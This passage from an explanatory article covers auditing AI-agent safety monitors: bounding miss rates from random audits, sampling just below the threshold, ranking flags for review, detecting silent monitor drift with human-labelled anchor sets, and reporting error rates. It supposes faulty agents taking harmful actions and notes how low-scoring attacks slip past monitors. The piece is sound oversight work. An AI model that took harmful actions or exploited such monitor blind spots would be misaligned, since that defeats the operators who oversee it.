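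This is a limit on prevalence, which divides missed harm by all unflagged items, and not on the miss rate. Under the 1% false-alarm cap, the better monitor leaves about 99,000 actions unflagged each day and catches 7.5 harmful ones. After 3,000 clean audits, up to 0.1% of the unflagged actions, or 99 a day, could still be harmful. The miss rate could then be as high as

99 / (99 + 7.5) = 93%

The true miss rate in the example is 25%. Reviewers would need about 40,000 clean audits just to show that it is below 50%, and a sample that large would probably contain one of the missed actions. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic evidence specialists, notes the same difficulty in document review, where estimating recall from random samples becomes burdensome if relevant documents are very rare.

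Random audits are better at exposing large failures. If the monitor missed all 2,000 of the faulty agent's harmful actions in the earlier example, 50 random audits would have a 64% chance of including at least one. Like 50 planted items, they lower the false-alarm cap to 0.95%, which reduces the catch rate by about 0.6 percentage points. At 50 a day, 3,000 audits take 60 days.

The company can find misses faster by drawing more of the sample from just below the threshold. In the example, 2.4 of the 2.5 missed actions score between 0.67 and 2.33. One action in 10,000 is harmful in that range, compared with one in 40,000 among all unflagged actions. The company must still audit some of the lowest-scoring actions, because an attack the monitor fails to recognize may score that low. It must then weight the results to account for how often it sampled each range.

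Some audits should also recheck items that people have already judged. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only the unselected documents can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling documents that reviewers marked relevant or irrelevant. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide to document-review software, describes one test that samples only the unselected documents and another that samples the whole project. For the company, this means rechecking some flags that reviewers closed as harmless.

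Operators who cap misses have an easier task, because when harm is rare, the share of traffic a filter blocks is close to its false-alarm rate. They can still waste effort by keeping misses far below the cap. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) found that overshooting a recall target is a major source of excess cost in document review. Earlier evaluations had treated overshooting as harmless or even desirable.

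### Which flags to open first

In an error rate, a deleted scratch file and a fraudulent payment each count as one harmful item. But if a flagged payment has a 1% chance of being harmful, a flagged file edit has a 10% chance, and a harmful payment would do 100 times as much damage as a harmful edit, then reviewing the payment is ten times as valuable. This is true even though the payment has the lower score.

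Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank items by

risk × correctability × impact / cost of review

Correctability is how easily a reviewer can fix the problem. For an agent's action, it could depend on whether the company can still stop or undo it. A payment that has already gone out would rank low, although reviewing it might still expose a faulty agent.

Park and colleagues tested their ranking on 720 generated answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of which were wrong, assuming reviewers could check 20% of the answers. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and their ranking left 60.0%. But their ranking sent reviewers about 102 answers that had a definite correction, compared with 43 when ranking by risk alone. Park and colleagues created the errors themselves and assigned the correctability scores by judgement,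 so the experiment tests the ranking more than it tests any real review process.

But the ranking also left more severity-weighted error unreviewed than ranking by risk alone, because the worst errors were often hard to correct. None of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding reached a reviewer. A company that used such a ranking for safety would need to reserve some audits for severe flags, however hard they are to correct.

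### Detecting changes in the monitor

When the number of flags rises, either the agents' work or the monitor has changed. Many operators access their monitor through another company's service, and that company may replace the underlying model without notice.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people labelled before monitoring began. The current model keeps rescoring the anchors while it scores new traffic. New traffic can't change the anchors, so if their scores move relative to the human labels, the scoring model has changed. Li studied models that judge the quality of AI products, but the method also applies to safety monitors.

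Repeated checking increases false alarms. Li applied an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new observation, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the streams that hadn't changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets make no profit on average, and the chance that a stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 1 in 20, however often the stream is checked. Li raises the growth required for an alarm because the method runs several bets at once.

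This method detected a silent change of model version in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt changed the scores, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. If both the product and the judge appear to drift at about the same time, the rule attributes the drift to the judge, because a changed judge makes the evidence about the product unreliable.

Li tracks the average gap between scores and labels, but a monitor with a 1% cap on false alarms depends on the highest scores it gives harmless cases, and these can shift while the average barely moves. The company should also count how many harmless anchors exceed the threshold. It would expect about ten in 1,000. Thirty would suggest that the monitor had changed, and the company could recalibrate it before looking for a change in its agents.

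### What to report

Ray's proposed minimum standard for filters includes the target pair of error rates, the calibration population, the size of attack the guarantee can withstand, and whether the agent can see that the filter blocked it. Gao's list has eight items, among them what the monitor predicts, what information it receives, and when it reads that information. A short report on any monitor needs at least the five entries below, which are filled in for the company's better monitor.

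| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Both error rates | False alarms at most 1%; misses 30%, or 90 of 300 test attacks |
| Alarm unit | One action |
| Calibration population | 3,000 independent harmless actions from last month's logs; testers wrote the attacks |
| Confidence | 95% for the false-alarm cap; 95% interval of 25% to 35% for misses on attacks of this kind |
| What happens to a flag | A reviewer reads it the same day, after the action has taken effect; the agent isn't told |

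A report on a system with two thresholds should also include the share of work that falls between them, the error rates of the further check on that work, and what happens when that check reaches capacity.

Gao treats a change in any of the eight items as a new claim, which needs either its own evidence or a stated assumption linking it to the old claim. If the company started counting alarms by task instead of by action, it would need a new calibration set before it could report 1% again.
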